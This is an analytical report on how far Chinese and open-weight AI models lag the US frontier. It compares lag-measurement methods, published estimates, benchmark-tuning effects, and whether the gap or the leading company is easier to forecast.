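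Hassabis had estimated only how far behind China was, but TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported him as suggesting that China would close the gap in months. That is a much bolder claim, because a country can stay the same distance behind without catching up. Hassabis doubted that Chinese companies could make new breakthroughs of their own. investingLive (2026), summarizing the CNBC report, raised the possibility that the gap would widen as the United States built more data centres.

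### Claims about Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Its main evidence was that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. K3 had also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking. Axios' launch-day article, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), was more cautious, warning that early benchmarks might overstate how reliable the model was at real work.

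American models still led on broader measures. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and scored five points below Fable 5 on the ECI. July's Polymarket contract on Arena's text ranking also resolved in Anthropic's favor.

Moonshot's own figures don't support the headline either. Of the 35 benchmarks for which the company published results, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot also chose the benchmarks. Two-thirds covered vision or agentic tasks, and none covered very long documents, cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

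According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. That forecast is still open, because K3 did not match Fable on the ECI. If it had, the analysts would have been at least five months too pessimistic about China, as they seemed to be at first. scaling01 got a similar date by extending the trend in Chinese ECI scores, which reaches 161, roughly Fable 5's level, in March 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027.

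With the same method, the Chinese trend passes the American one in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. scaling01 trusts the ECI more because 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agentic tasks and short coding problems, which developers can easily target in training. That argument is reasonable, but a prediction of whether China will overtake the US can still depend entirely on the choice of index.

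Forecasts of K3's ECI score were much more accurate than the claims about who was ahead. Before Epoch published a score, scaling01 guessed 156 to 157, another commentator guessed 157 to 158, and scaling01's followers guessed 158 to 159. A formula that converts Artificial Analysis scores into ECI scores gave 158.3. Epoch's figure on 1 September was 157.3, so every forecast was within two points.

The boldest prediction that month came from Srinivas Padmanabhuni, technology chief of AiEnsured, who told NDTV that a gap of ten months had shrunk to four and would soon disappear. He was reacting to the AI Security Institute's finding that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. His six-month drop came from comparing the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one. The midpoint fell by two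 and a half months, from eight to five and a half.

Even a steady decline might not reach zero, because the leaders keep improving. By 11 November, Anthropic's best model had an ECI score of 174, well above that of any model available in July.

### Downloads, price and capability

Several of these forecasts conflated different kinds of leadership. *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, November 2025) gave China's lead in downloads of open-source models as one reason Huang might be right. The figure came from a16z, an American venture capital firm. Downloads show that developers like free Chinese models, but they are weak evidence of which country has the best model, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their strongest models for download.

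A lead in downloads can also help American companies. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Cursor, an American coding company, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, and that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Kimi's outputs to train its own model.

The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that K3 "commoditizes frontier models", because 98% of customers would not pay 10 to 20 times more for a difference of 1 or 2%. Axios reported a much smaller saving of 40% compared with Claude Opus 4.8, though Graylin may have had more expensive models in mind. Graylin accepts that K3 is slightly worse, and his forecast about what customers will buy could come true without China ever leading on capability.

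*Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) connected a fall in technology shares with K3. That fall is also poor evidence that K3 is better than more expensive models, because investors have good reason to worry about a cheap model that is almost as good.

Kai-Fu Lee later separated these questions. In a talk at a San Francisco conference, reported by VentureBeat, he predicted that China would dominate consumer AI apps and robot manufacturing, while the United States would keep its lead in advanced research and AI for businesses. This forecast is easier to score than his 2018 one and partly reverses it, since in 2018 he thought China might soon lead in business AI.

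### The best arguments on each side

The strongest case for China rests on its researchers, its electricity supply, open release and its recent progress. Huang said in August 2025 that about half of the world's AI researchers were in China. Nolan says Chinese companies get subsidized electricity and quick approval for data centres, while Microsoft had chips sitting unused because it could not find enough power for them. If electricity becomes the main limit on AI, that advantage will grow each year. Chinese developers also release their models openly, so several capable developers can use each improvement and China doesn't depend on one company's success. scaling01 found that since autumn 2025 Chinese developers had raised their scores on the Artificial Analysis index faster than American ones, although they had less computing power.

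A less flattering explanation for that last point, which scaling01 also gives, is that following is easier than leading. The leader has already shown what works, and a follower can train on the leader's outputs. Both advantages shrink as the follower gets closer, so they better explain how China stayed within months of the frontier than how it would get ahead.

The case for the United States rests first on chips and money. Chinese chipmakers "can't get the volume", the China expert Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent, so cheap electricity is of limited use to a company with too few chips. Moonshot ran into this problem less than two days after launching K3, when it stopped taking new subscribers because its computers were nearly full. Schmidt's worry about funding and 01.AI's decision to stop training giant models also support this case.

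The other American advantage is in models that haven't been released to the public. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, almost five months before K3, and scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161, higher than K3's. Anthropic gave access to only a small group of outside organizations, so rankings of publicly released models left it out.

Counting Mythos Preview from its first day inside Anthropic would add only nine days to the lag, because OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which also scores higher than K3, on 5 March. The models that came next matter more. scaling01 suspected in July that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. By autumn both companies had released those models, with scores of 164 and 166. If GPT-6 was ready in July, K3 was about nine points behind the best American model on the day it came out, instead of five.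 Moonshot and its Chinese rivals may also have had stronger unreleased models, and outsiders can't check what either side had.

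## How far behind the leader are the followers, and how steady is the gap?

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), China's best models trailed America's by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and by about six months between late January and mid-July 2026. Estimates of the lag for open-weight models range from three to ten months, depending mainly on the tests used. A single company's lag is much less steady. Meta, for example, was five months behind the frontier in July 2024 and more than 19 months behind in February 2026.

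### Computing a lag

A follower's lag is the time between the leader first reaching a given level and the follower reaching it. In Epoch AI's July 2026 table, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which came out on 19 May 2026, scored 153.19. The first American model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.43. Qwen3.7-Max was 182 days behind, or about six months.

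Another method is to divide the score gap by the rate of progress. When Qwen3.7-Max came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.29, a gap of 8.10 points. The best score has risen by roughly 15 points a year since spring 2024, so the lag is

8.10 / 15 = 0.54 years,

or about six and a half months. The two answers are close because the frontier had advanced at nearly its usual pace since November. They differ more when progress has been unusually fast or slow.

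Measuring the lag by looking up dates is inexact because the leading score rises in jumps, and no American model scored exactly 153.19. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, scored 2.7 points lower, and Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher six weeks later. scaling01 therefore gives both dates and reports the lag as a range.

Near-ties also make the gap harder to measure. When Epoch AI compares the United States and China, it treats scores within one point as equal and counts the gap from the last day the leading American model was no better than China's. By that rule, the two countries' models were level until GPT-5.2 Pro came out on 11 December 2025 with a score of 154.72.

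| Method | Lag of Qwen3.7-Max at release |
|---|---|
| Since an American model first led by more than one point | 159 days (5.2 months) |
| Since an American model first reached the same score | 182 days (6.0 months) |
| Score gap divided by 15 points a year | 197 days (6.5 months) |
| Since the release of the last American leader with a lower score | 224 days (7.4 months) |

All four answers come from the same table of scores, so two published lags can differ by a month or two just because they were calculated differently.

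Small errors in a score often don't change a lag measured by looking up release dates. In July 2026, scaling01 gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 and a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch later scored K3 almost two points higher, but the range stayed the same because both scores fall between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Trend lines fitted to each country's best models gave a longer lag of 6.1 months.

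These lags are all backward-looking, meaning they measure the time since the leader reached the follower's present level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which nobody knows until the follower gets there. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 matched several of its scores on 20 January 2025. The lag is 4.3 months either way, but a backward-looking series dates it to January and a forward-looking one to September.

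*How far behind are open models?* (2026) uses the backward-looking measure because a forward-looking average for recent months could include only the gaps that followers had already closed, which are the short ones.

### Why the lag rises and falls

Until a follower releases a better model, its lag grows by one month every month. A new release can cut the lag sharply, but the lag then starts growing again, so a graph of it looks like saw teeth.

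The table below shows the lag for each model that set a new Chinese record on the ECI from January to July 2026, counted from the date an American model first reached the same score. The scores are from Epoch's July table, except K3's, which is from September.

| Released (2026) | Best Chinese model | ECI score | First American model at that level | Lag the day before | Lag on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
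| 27 Jan | Kimi K2.5 | 148.38 | GPT-5 | 9.4 months | 5.7 months |
| 31 Mar | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 149.40 | GPT-5 | 7.7 months | 7.8 months |
| 7 Apr | GLM-5.1 | 150.67 | Gemini 3 Pro | 8.0 months | 4.6 months |
| 20 Apr | Kimi K2.6 | 151.41 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months | 5.0 months |
| 19 May | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.19 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.9 months | 6.0 months |
| 16 Jul | Kimi K3 | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 7.9 months | 4.4 months |

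From the release of Kimi K2.5 to the day before K3, China's lag averaged six and a half months. With Epoch's one-point allowance for ties, it averaged about six months, compared with seven for 2023 to 2025. The change was small, even though China's best model changed five times between the two Kimi releases.

The timing of an estimate matters more than this slow drift. When K3 came out, Axios reported that American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Those estimates matched the lag on 15 July but overstated it a day later.

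Half of the releases in the table did not shorten the lag. Qwen3.7-Max raised China's best score by 1.8 points, but Gemini 3 Pro was the first American model to reach both the old score and the new one, so the score gap narrowed while the lag kept growing.

A new American record has no immediate effect on the lag. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April, the score gap between the two countries jumped from 6.5 points to 9.9, but the lag grew by only one day. A big American advance lengthens the lag only later, if Chinese developers take longer than usual to match it. So a short lag just after such a release is weak evidence that China is about to catch up.

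The longest Chinese lag in Epoch's data was 14 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until a Chinese model matched it in May 2024.

### Published estimates

Several groups have measured how far Chinese or open-weight models trail the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Clark (2026) quotes cybersecurity results from the UK's AI Security Institute in *Import AI 465*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the nonprofit METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026) gives the most recent estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using scores from Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects Epoch's own results on several subjects.

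| Published | Follower | Measure | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | Models that run on a home computer's graphics card | Several benchmarks | 12 or less | Epoch AI |
| Oct 2025 | Open-weight models | ECI, 2023 to Oct 2025 | 3.5 on average | Epoch AI |
| After Dec 2025 | Chinese models | ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests in five fields | 8 | CAISI |
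| May 2026 | Open-weight models | ECI, Jan to May 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | Open-weight models | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| 2026 | Open-weight models | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Jul 2026 | Two leading open-weight models | UK government cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 | Clark |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
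| Sep 2026 | Open-weight models | Length of tasks | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Sep 2026 | Open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 | Epoch AI |
| Oct 2026 | Open-weight models | Epoch's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Dec 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis scores | 3 (93 days) | Raschka |
| Dec 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | Artificial Analysis scores | 6 (177 days) | Raschka |

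By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models can.

Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a looser estimate, that open models have been 6 to 18 months behind throughout their history. It calls this stability remarkable, given how much smaller their developers' budgets are. Most of the measured lags are near or below 6 months.

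The table can't show a trend, because its rows measure different things. The drop from CAISI's eight months in May to Raschka's three in December is weak evidence of rapid catching up, because Raschka's figure is based on the Artificial Analysis index, where lags tend to be short. K3 was only about a month and a half behind on that index in July, which suggests that the best Chinese model had fallen further behind by December. This evidence is also weak, because Artificial Analysis changed its set of tests in September.

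### Tuning to tests

*How far behind are open models?* finds that open-weight models lag almost twice as far behind on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, as on public ones. This is probably because developers of open models tune them to the public tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data.

The method sets a series of score levels on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when the first closed model passes each level to when the first open model does. Across about 110 such measurements, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests.

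CAISI found an even larger difference with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

| Test | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
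|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Contest mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench, private | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |

The first two tests are public and nearly solved, so no model can lead by much on them. The other three are also harder and cover different skills, so their secrecy is only one possible reason for DeepSeek's lower scores.

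Some evidence also suggests that tuning isn't the main reason for the long lag CAISI found. The ECI relies heavily on public benchmarks, yet it shows nearly the same lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That model scored 149.73 in Epoch's July table, and the first American model at that level was GPT-5, released eight and a half months before it.

DeepSeek was not China's best developer on the ECI that month. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out four days before V4 Pro and was only five months behind. CAISI described V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model it had tested, so CAISI's eight-month estimate may overstate China's lag. The five-month figure may understate the lag if Kimi's higher score came partly from tuning.

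Private tests have biases too, and several make open models look further behind than they are. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies so that the developer doesn't see the questions, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a private benchmark, because it funded the test. Benchmarks also tend to include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given score early by luck.

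*How far behind are open models?* suggests that open models' lag is probably longer on real work than on private tests, because large closed developers have more business customers and get more feedback from real use. This is a reasonable guess, but the benchmark data can't confirm it.

### Choice of subject

A model can trail the leader by different amounts on different tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, is an example. According to scaling01, many of Z.ai's reported coding results put it close to Claude Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old. Clark reports that on the AI Security Institute's 70 tests of narrow cybersecurity skills, its closest match was Claude Opus 4.6, from 4.3 months earlier. On the institute's long simulated attacks, it was level only with Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2.

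Long tasks may reveal weaknesses that short ones don't, because a model has to stick to a plan and recover from its mistakes. Long tasks are also harder to train for directly.

Kimi K3 shows an even wider spread. It ranked first in Arena's front-end coding ranking, but the joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) put it well below the frontier in cybersecurity. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

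The assessment does not convert these results into months. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users can't do, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap in what the public can do with the models is therefore smaller than the gap in capability.

### Ties and group membership

Epoch AI's average lags for open-weight models are short partly because its May 2026 analysis counts an open model as having caught up unless the data clearly show that the older closed model is better. To check this, Epoch repeatedly draws a random sample of the benchmark results and recalculates every score. The open model has caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these trials.

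Epoch's test is generous to open models. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months rather than four. A six-month lag also fits better with the average score gap of eight points, which is a little over six months of progress at 15 points a year.

In an October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI wrote that the gap had sometimes "closed completely", citing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the summer of 2024. But Llama scored two points lower than Claude in that analysis, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored slightly higher than Llama, had come out ten weeks before it.

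SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* reaches a different conclusion about Llama 3.1 405B by using tests suited to each period. The model scored 86 on a scale where 100 means the best result on every test. No open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o.

It is unclear whether the open-weight lag grew between Epoch's two reports. The October estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the later estimate of four months falls well within that range. Epoch also averaged the lag over capability levels in the first report but over days in the second. *How far behind are open models?* provides stronger evidence of growth because it uses one method throughout.

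The Chinese lag of seven months is longer than the open-weight lag of three or four, even though nearly all of China's leading models have open weights. Part of the difference comes from Epoch's generous treatment of ties. Another part comes from Meta's releases, which were often the best open models before 2025 and so shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. When *How far behind are open models?* repeats its analysis with Chinese models only, the results barely change from July 2024 onwards, but the lag before then is notably longer.

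### Revised scores and release dates

Epoch's score updates can change the estimated lag between models long after their release. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.60 in the table published with the US–China analysis and 146.64 in July 2026. How much that roughly two-point increase changes the lag depends on the method used to calculate it.

- Looking up the first American model at the same level gives OpenAI's o3 in both tables, so the lag stays at seven and a half months.
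- Dividing the score gap by 15 points a year gives seven and a half months with the older scores and less than five and a half with the newer ones.
- With Epoch's one-point allowance, the newer score counts as level with o3, which shortens the lag by at least seven weeks.

In October 2025, Epoch warned that open models probably looked further behind than they were, because it did not yet have enough results to score some of the newest ones.

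The choice of release date can also add weeks to the measured lag. xAI announced Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, but Epoch's table dates the model to 9 April, when developers could first build on it. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July, so the lag would be 11 days longer for anyone who wanted to download it.

A larger problem is that all these lags are measured between models the public can use or at least knows about. American companies sometimes have a stronger model for months before customers do, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. scaling01 adds that American developers test their models for safety much more thoroughly, which could hide about another month of their lead. If followers release models sooner after training than leaders do, the public lag is shorter than the lag between the laboratories.

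### Companies compared with groups

Individual companies' lags vary far more than those of whole groups. The table below shows each company's lag between spring 2024 and February 2026, measured against a straight line through the leading ECI scores. The lag is the time since the line passed the company's best score. A negative lag means the company's best model was ahead of the line.

| Company | Shortest lag | When | Longest lag | When |
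|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 months | Dec 2024 | 5.7 months | Sep 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 months | May 2024 | 7.2 months | May 2024 |
| xAI | 1.0 months | Jul 2025 | 11.5 months | Apr 2025 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 months | Feb 2025 | 7.1 months | Feb 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 months | Jan 2025 | 11.9 months | Dec 2024 |
| Alibaba | 3.3 months | Jul 2025 | 10.0 months | Apr 2025 |
| Mistral | 4.6 months | Jul 2024 | 17.8 months | Feb 2026 |
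| Meta | 5.0 months | Jul 2024 | 19.5 months | Feb 2026 |

A release can quickly change a company's position. Google and Anthropic each had their longest and shortest lags within the same month. DeepSeek went from almost 12 months behind to less than two in about four weeks by releasing V3 and then R1.

Meta's lag grew so long mainly because the company released no better model in the year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark.

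A group avoids most of these swings because its lag is always that of its best member. In April 2025, Alibaba was ten months behind, but DeepSeek's R1 was about five months behind, so China's lag was no more than about five months. In December 2024, DeepSeek had been almost 12 months behind, but Alibaba's lag stayed below that throughout this period.

Having several companies protects a country from a long lag only when those companies fall behind at different times. In spring 2024, no Chinese company had yet matched GPT-4, and China's lag reached 14 months.

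## Is the gap easier to forecast than the leader's name?

China's lag behind the United States, in months, has been easier to forecast than the name of the leading company, but only since late 2024. Even now, this depends on how large an error in the lag a forecaster can accept, and under one reasonable way of scoring the two forecasts, the lag is no easier to forecast.

### The best score and its owner

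Suppose four companies are equally good at building AI, so the score of each company's next model is a random draw from the same normal distribution, or bell curve. About two-thirds of draws land within one standard deviation, s, of the average.

The best of the four scores is on average 1.03s above the mean, with a standard deviation of only 0.70s. If s is 2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), that standard deviation is about 1.4 points, or five weeks of progress at 15 points a year. But each company has a 25% chance of having produced the best score, so a forecaster can expect to name the right one only one time in four.

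More competitors make the contrast stronger. With eight equal companies, the best score averages 1.42s above the mean, its standard deviation falls to 0.61s, and each company's chance of leading halves to 12.5%.

This model makes the score look easier to forecast than it is, because it assumes that the forecaster already knows the average, which actually keeps rising at an uncertain speed. The trend line that Epoch AI fitted to its scores of 1 September 2026 implied that a record-setting model released on 12 November would score 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to about 174. The record reported on 11 November was 174, at the top of that range and about five months of progress above the central forecast. Revisions to the scale during the autumn may explain some of the miss. Still, the trend line was well off on the score, while someone who assumed in August that Anthropic would still lead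 was right about the name.

Surprises that affect every company also make the best score harder to forecast. A new technique can improve all the companies' models at once, and a flaw in a popular benchmark can distort all their scores. If the correlation between any two companies' scores is 0.5, the standard deviation of the best score rises from 0.70s to 0.86s, while each company's chance of leading stays at 25%.

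Errors in AI measurements probably do overlap in this way. In an audit of evidence on AI progress, Costa found that 52 of 71 quantitative results came from one programme, METR's measurements of task length. Results that share tasks and methods can all be wrong in the same direction.

### Small and large differences

Now take two rivals whose true levels differ by d points. Each one's score is off by a random amount with standard deviation s, so the difference between their scores has standard deviation s√2. The chance that the weaker one comes out ahead is

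Φ(−d / (s√2)),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

If the two errors have correlation ρ, they partly cancel, and the formula becomes Φ(−d / (s√(2(1 − ρ)))). The table shows the results for the 0.29-point gap between the top two models in July 2026 and for a gap of 8.75 points, which is seven months of progress at 15 points a year.

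| s | Correlation | Weaker rival ahead, d = 0.29 | Weaker rival ahead, d = 8.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0 | 46% | 0.1% |
| 4 points | 0 | 48% | 6% |
| 8 points | 0 | 49% | 22% |
| 2 points | 0.5 | 44% | Less than 0.001% |
| 4 points | 0.5 | 47% | 1.4% |

The same formula therefore makes the leading company a toss-up and the leading country nearly certain, at least when s is small.

Two points is a fair value for measurement error alone. In Epoch AI's September data, the 90% intervals for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are each about six points wide, which implies a standard deviation just under 2. A forecast also has to allow for surprises in models that don't exist yet. If those surprises are independent and add up over time, s doubles each time the horizon quadruples. An s of 2 points at three months would be 4 points at one year and 8 points at four years. A seven-month American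 lead would then be almost safe over three months, fairly safe over one year and far from safe over four years.

Countries also have several companies each. If each side has three equal companies, the standard deviation of its best score is about 0.75s instead of s, so upsets become rarer. This effect shrinks if one cause, such as a chip shortage, holds back all of a country's companies at once.

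### Both forecasts on the same dates

The table compares the two persistence forecasts by showing the leading company and China's lag at six-month intervals, based on Epoch's September scores. The lag is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese score.

| Date | Leading company | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Jan 2024 | OpenAI | 9.6 months |
| 1 Jul 2024 | Anthropic | 15.6 months |
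| 1 Jan 2025 | OpenAI | 3.6 months |
| 1 Jul 2025 | OpenAI | 6.4 months |
| 1 Jan 2026 | OpenAI | 8.5 months |
| 1 Jul 2026 | Anthropic | 6.6 months |

Someone who always predicted no change over the next six months would have named the right company two times out of five. Their predictions of the lag would have been off by 6.0, 12.0, 2.8, 2.1 and 1.9 months.

Five forecasts are too few to compare, so the next table shows the same test for forecasts made on the first day of every month from January 2024 to September 2026. The last two columns include only forecasts made from October 2024 onwards.

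| Horizon | Company right | Average error in lag | Company right, from Oct 2024 | Average error in lag, from Oct 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 72% | 1.6 months | 78% | 1.3 months |
| 3 months | 53% | 2.9 months | 67% | 1.6 months |
| 6 months | 52% | 4.3 months | 61% | 1.6 months |
| 12 months | 52% | 5.5 months | 58% | 2.4 months |

This test leaves out most of GPT-4's long lead, so its hit rates for companies are lower than those from the daily test that began in March 2023.

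The lag forecasts improved so much because China's lag fell from 18 months to three on 19 September 2024, when Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B. Every earlier forecast that reached past that date was badly wrong. Choosing October 2024 as the starting point relies on knowing when the drop happened, so the right-hand columns make the lag look easier to forecast than it would have seemed at the time.

The drop was so large because the best American score had risen by less than four points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Qwen2.5-72B raised the best Chinese score by about the same amount, which was enough to cut the lag by 15 months.

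A score error, like a score gap, amounts to fewer months when the frontier rises faster. A two-point error equals four months when the frontier rises by 6 points a year, but less than two months when it rises by 14. China's lag has probably become easier to forecast partly because American progress sped up, and a slowdown in that progress would make it harder again.

Near-ties can therefore change the measured lag a lot, as well as the ranking. In June 2024, Qwen2-72B scored 0.85 points below GPT-4. One more point would have put it above GPT-4 and cut China's lag from almost 15 months to just over three. The effect is smaller when the frontier is moving quickly. Between July and September 2026, revised scores moved Qwen3.7-Max from just below Gemini 3 Pro to just above it, which reduced its lag on release from 182 days to 159.

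Treating scores within one point as tied, as Epoch does in its comparison of the two countries, reduces the average six-month error from 4.3 months to 3.4. For forecasts made since October 2024, the average error barely changes, rising from 1.6 months to 1.7.

The monthly figures make the evidence look more extensive than it is. Since January 2024, new Chinese models have shortened the lag only eight times, and the lead has passed between companies nine times.

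### Comparing errors in months with errors in names

A company forecast is right or wrong, while a lag forecast is off by some number of months. One way to compare them is to count a lag forecast as right if it is within three months of the actual lag. By that measure, 67% of the six-month lag forecasts were right, compared with 52% of the company forecasts. Since October 2024, all 18 lag forecasts have been right, compared with 11 of the 18 company forecasts.

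Only about 30% of all the lag forecasts were within two months of the actual lag, though. The lag can look easier or harder to forecast than the leader's name, depending on how much error the scorer allows.

Yes-or-no questions show the same problem. For the question "Will China be more than six months behind?", assuming that the answer would be the same six months later was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than for the leading company. China's lag has often been close to six months, so this question is about as hard to call as a tie between two models. The same assumption was right every time on whether China would be behind at all. A question about an aggregate is easy only when its threshold is far from the likely answer.

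Both forecasts can also be compared with a crude rule that gives the same answer every time. Always forecasting a lag of seven months would have produced an average error of 2.8 months at the six-month horizon, compared with 4.3 for persistence, which assumes the current value won't change. Always naming OpenAI would have been right 70% of the time, compared with 52% for persistence. The fixed answer was better in both cases, although a forecaster in 2024 could not have known which answer to fix.

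Epoch AI calculated its seven-month average from models released up to the end of 2025, so later months test it on new data. If used to forecast the lag on the first day of each month from February to September 2026, it would have been off by 1.1 months on average. A forecast that OpenAI would lead would have been right on five of the same eight dates. This is the best evidence that the lag is easier to forecast than the leader's name, although Epoch's average uses a slightly different rule for ties.

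The result reverses when errors in naming the leader are also measured in months. On 1 January 2026, a persistence forecast for July named OpenAI. Anthropic led in July, but OpenAI's best model was 0.77 points behind, less than three weeks of progress. Across the 13 wrong six-month forecasts, the named company was 3.5 points behind the leader on average. If correct forecasts count as zero, the average over all 27 is 1.7 points, or 1.3 months, much less than the 4.3-month error for the lag. Since October 2024, the errors are 0.8 months for names and 1.6 months for the lag.

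These two numbers measure slightly different things. One is the error in a forecast of the gap, and the other is the gap between the company someone picked and the best one. But the comparison matters to anyone who acts on a forecast. The leader's name is hard to forecast because the top companies are so close, and for the same reason a customer who picks the wrong supplier loses little. A trader in a prediction market who picks the wrong company loses the whole stake, however small the gap.

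### Published forecasts of the lag

Most published lags are measurements, but readers often use them as forecasts. In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. A year later, the best open-weight model on the ECI was 6.5 months behind, so anyone who had expected the earlier lag to last would have been too pessimistic about open models.

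Part of that error came from the starting measurement. On the ECI, which Epoch introduced later, the open-weight lag in November 2024 was only 4.4 months. A forecaster who used that figure would have been off by about two months in the other direction.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* shows the same drop in the lag on a different benchmark, WeirdML, which is a set of machine-learning tasks. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4's performance on it, but DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after only four months.

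Epoch AI's later estimates have been more accurate as forecasts. The average open-weight lag it published in October 2025 was within a month of the one it found for January to May 2026. The average score gap also barely changed, from seven points to eight. The choice of rule for when an open model has caught up makes a bigger difference than these changes.

Comparing the ten best models gives an even closer match. In 2025, Ho and colleagues noted that the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other on the scale behind the ECI, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. This puts the tenth model about 4.4 months behind the first. In Epoch's September 2026 data, the top ten span 5.36 points, or 4.6 months at a rate of 14 points a year.

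The companies in the top ten did change. The earlier ten included models from xAI. The later ten were five models from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one each from Google and Moonshot. The model of equal companies predicts this combination of a stable spread and changing names, but two dates are not enough to show that the spread is always this steady.

#### The assumptions in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. It calls the leading American company "OpenBrain" and the leading Chinese one "DeepCent". The authors invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, but they gave figures for how far competitors lag behind it, so they forecast the gap but not the leader's name.

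| Assumption | Period | Result on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Other American companies are 3 to 9 months behind | Late 2025 | On 1 Jan 2026, Google was 0.7 months behind, Anthropic 4.8, xAI 8.5 and Meta 15.6 |
| An open-weight model matches the leader's public model from late 2025 | Early 2026 | Kimi K3 was the first, in July 2026 |
| China is about six months behind | Mid-2026 | 6.6 months on 1 July and 4.9 on 1 August |
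| China is two months behind | August 2027 | Open |

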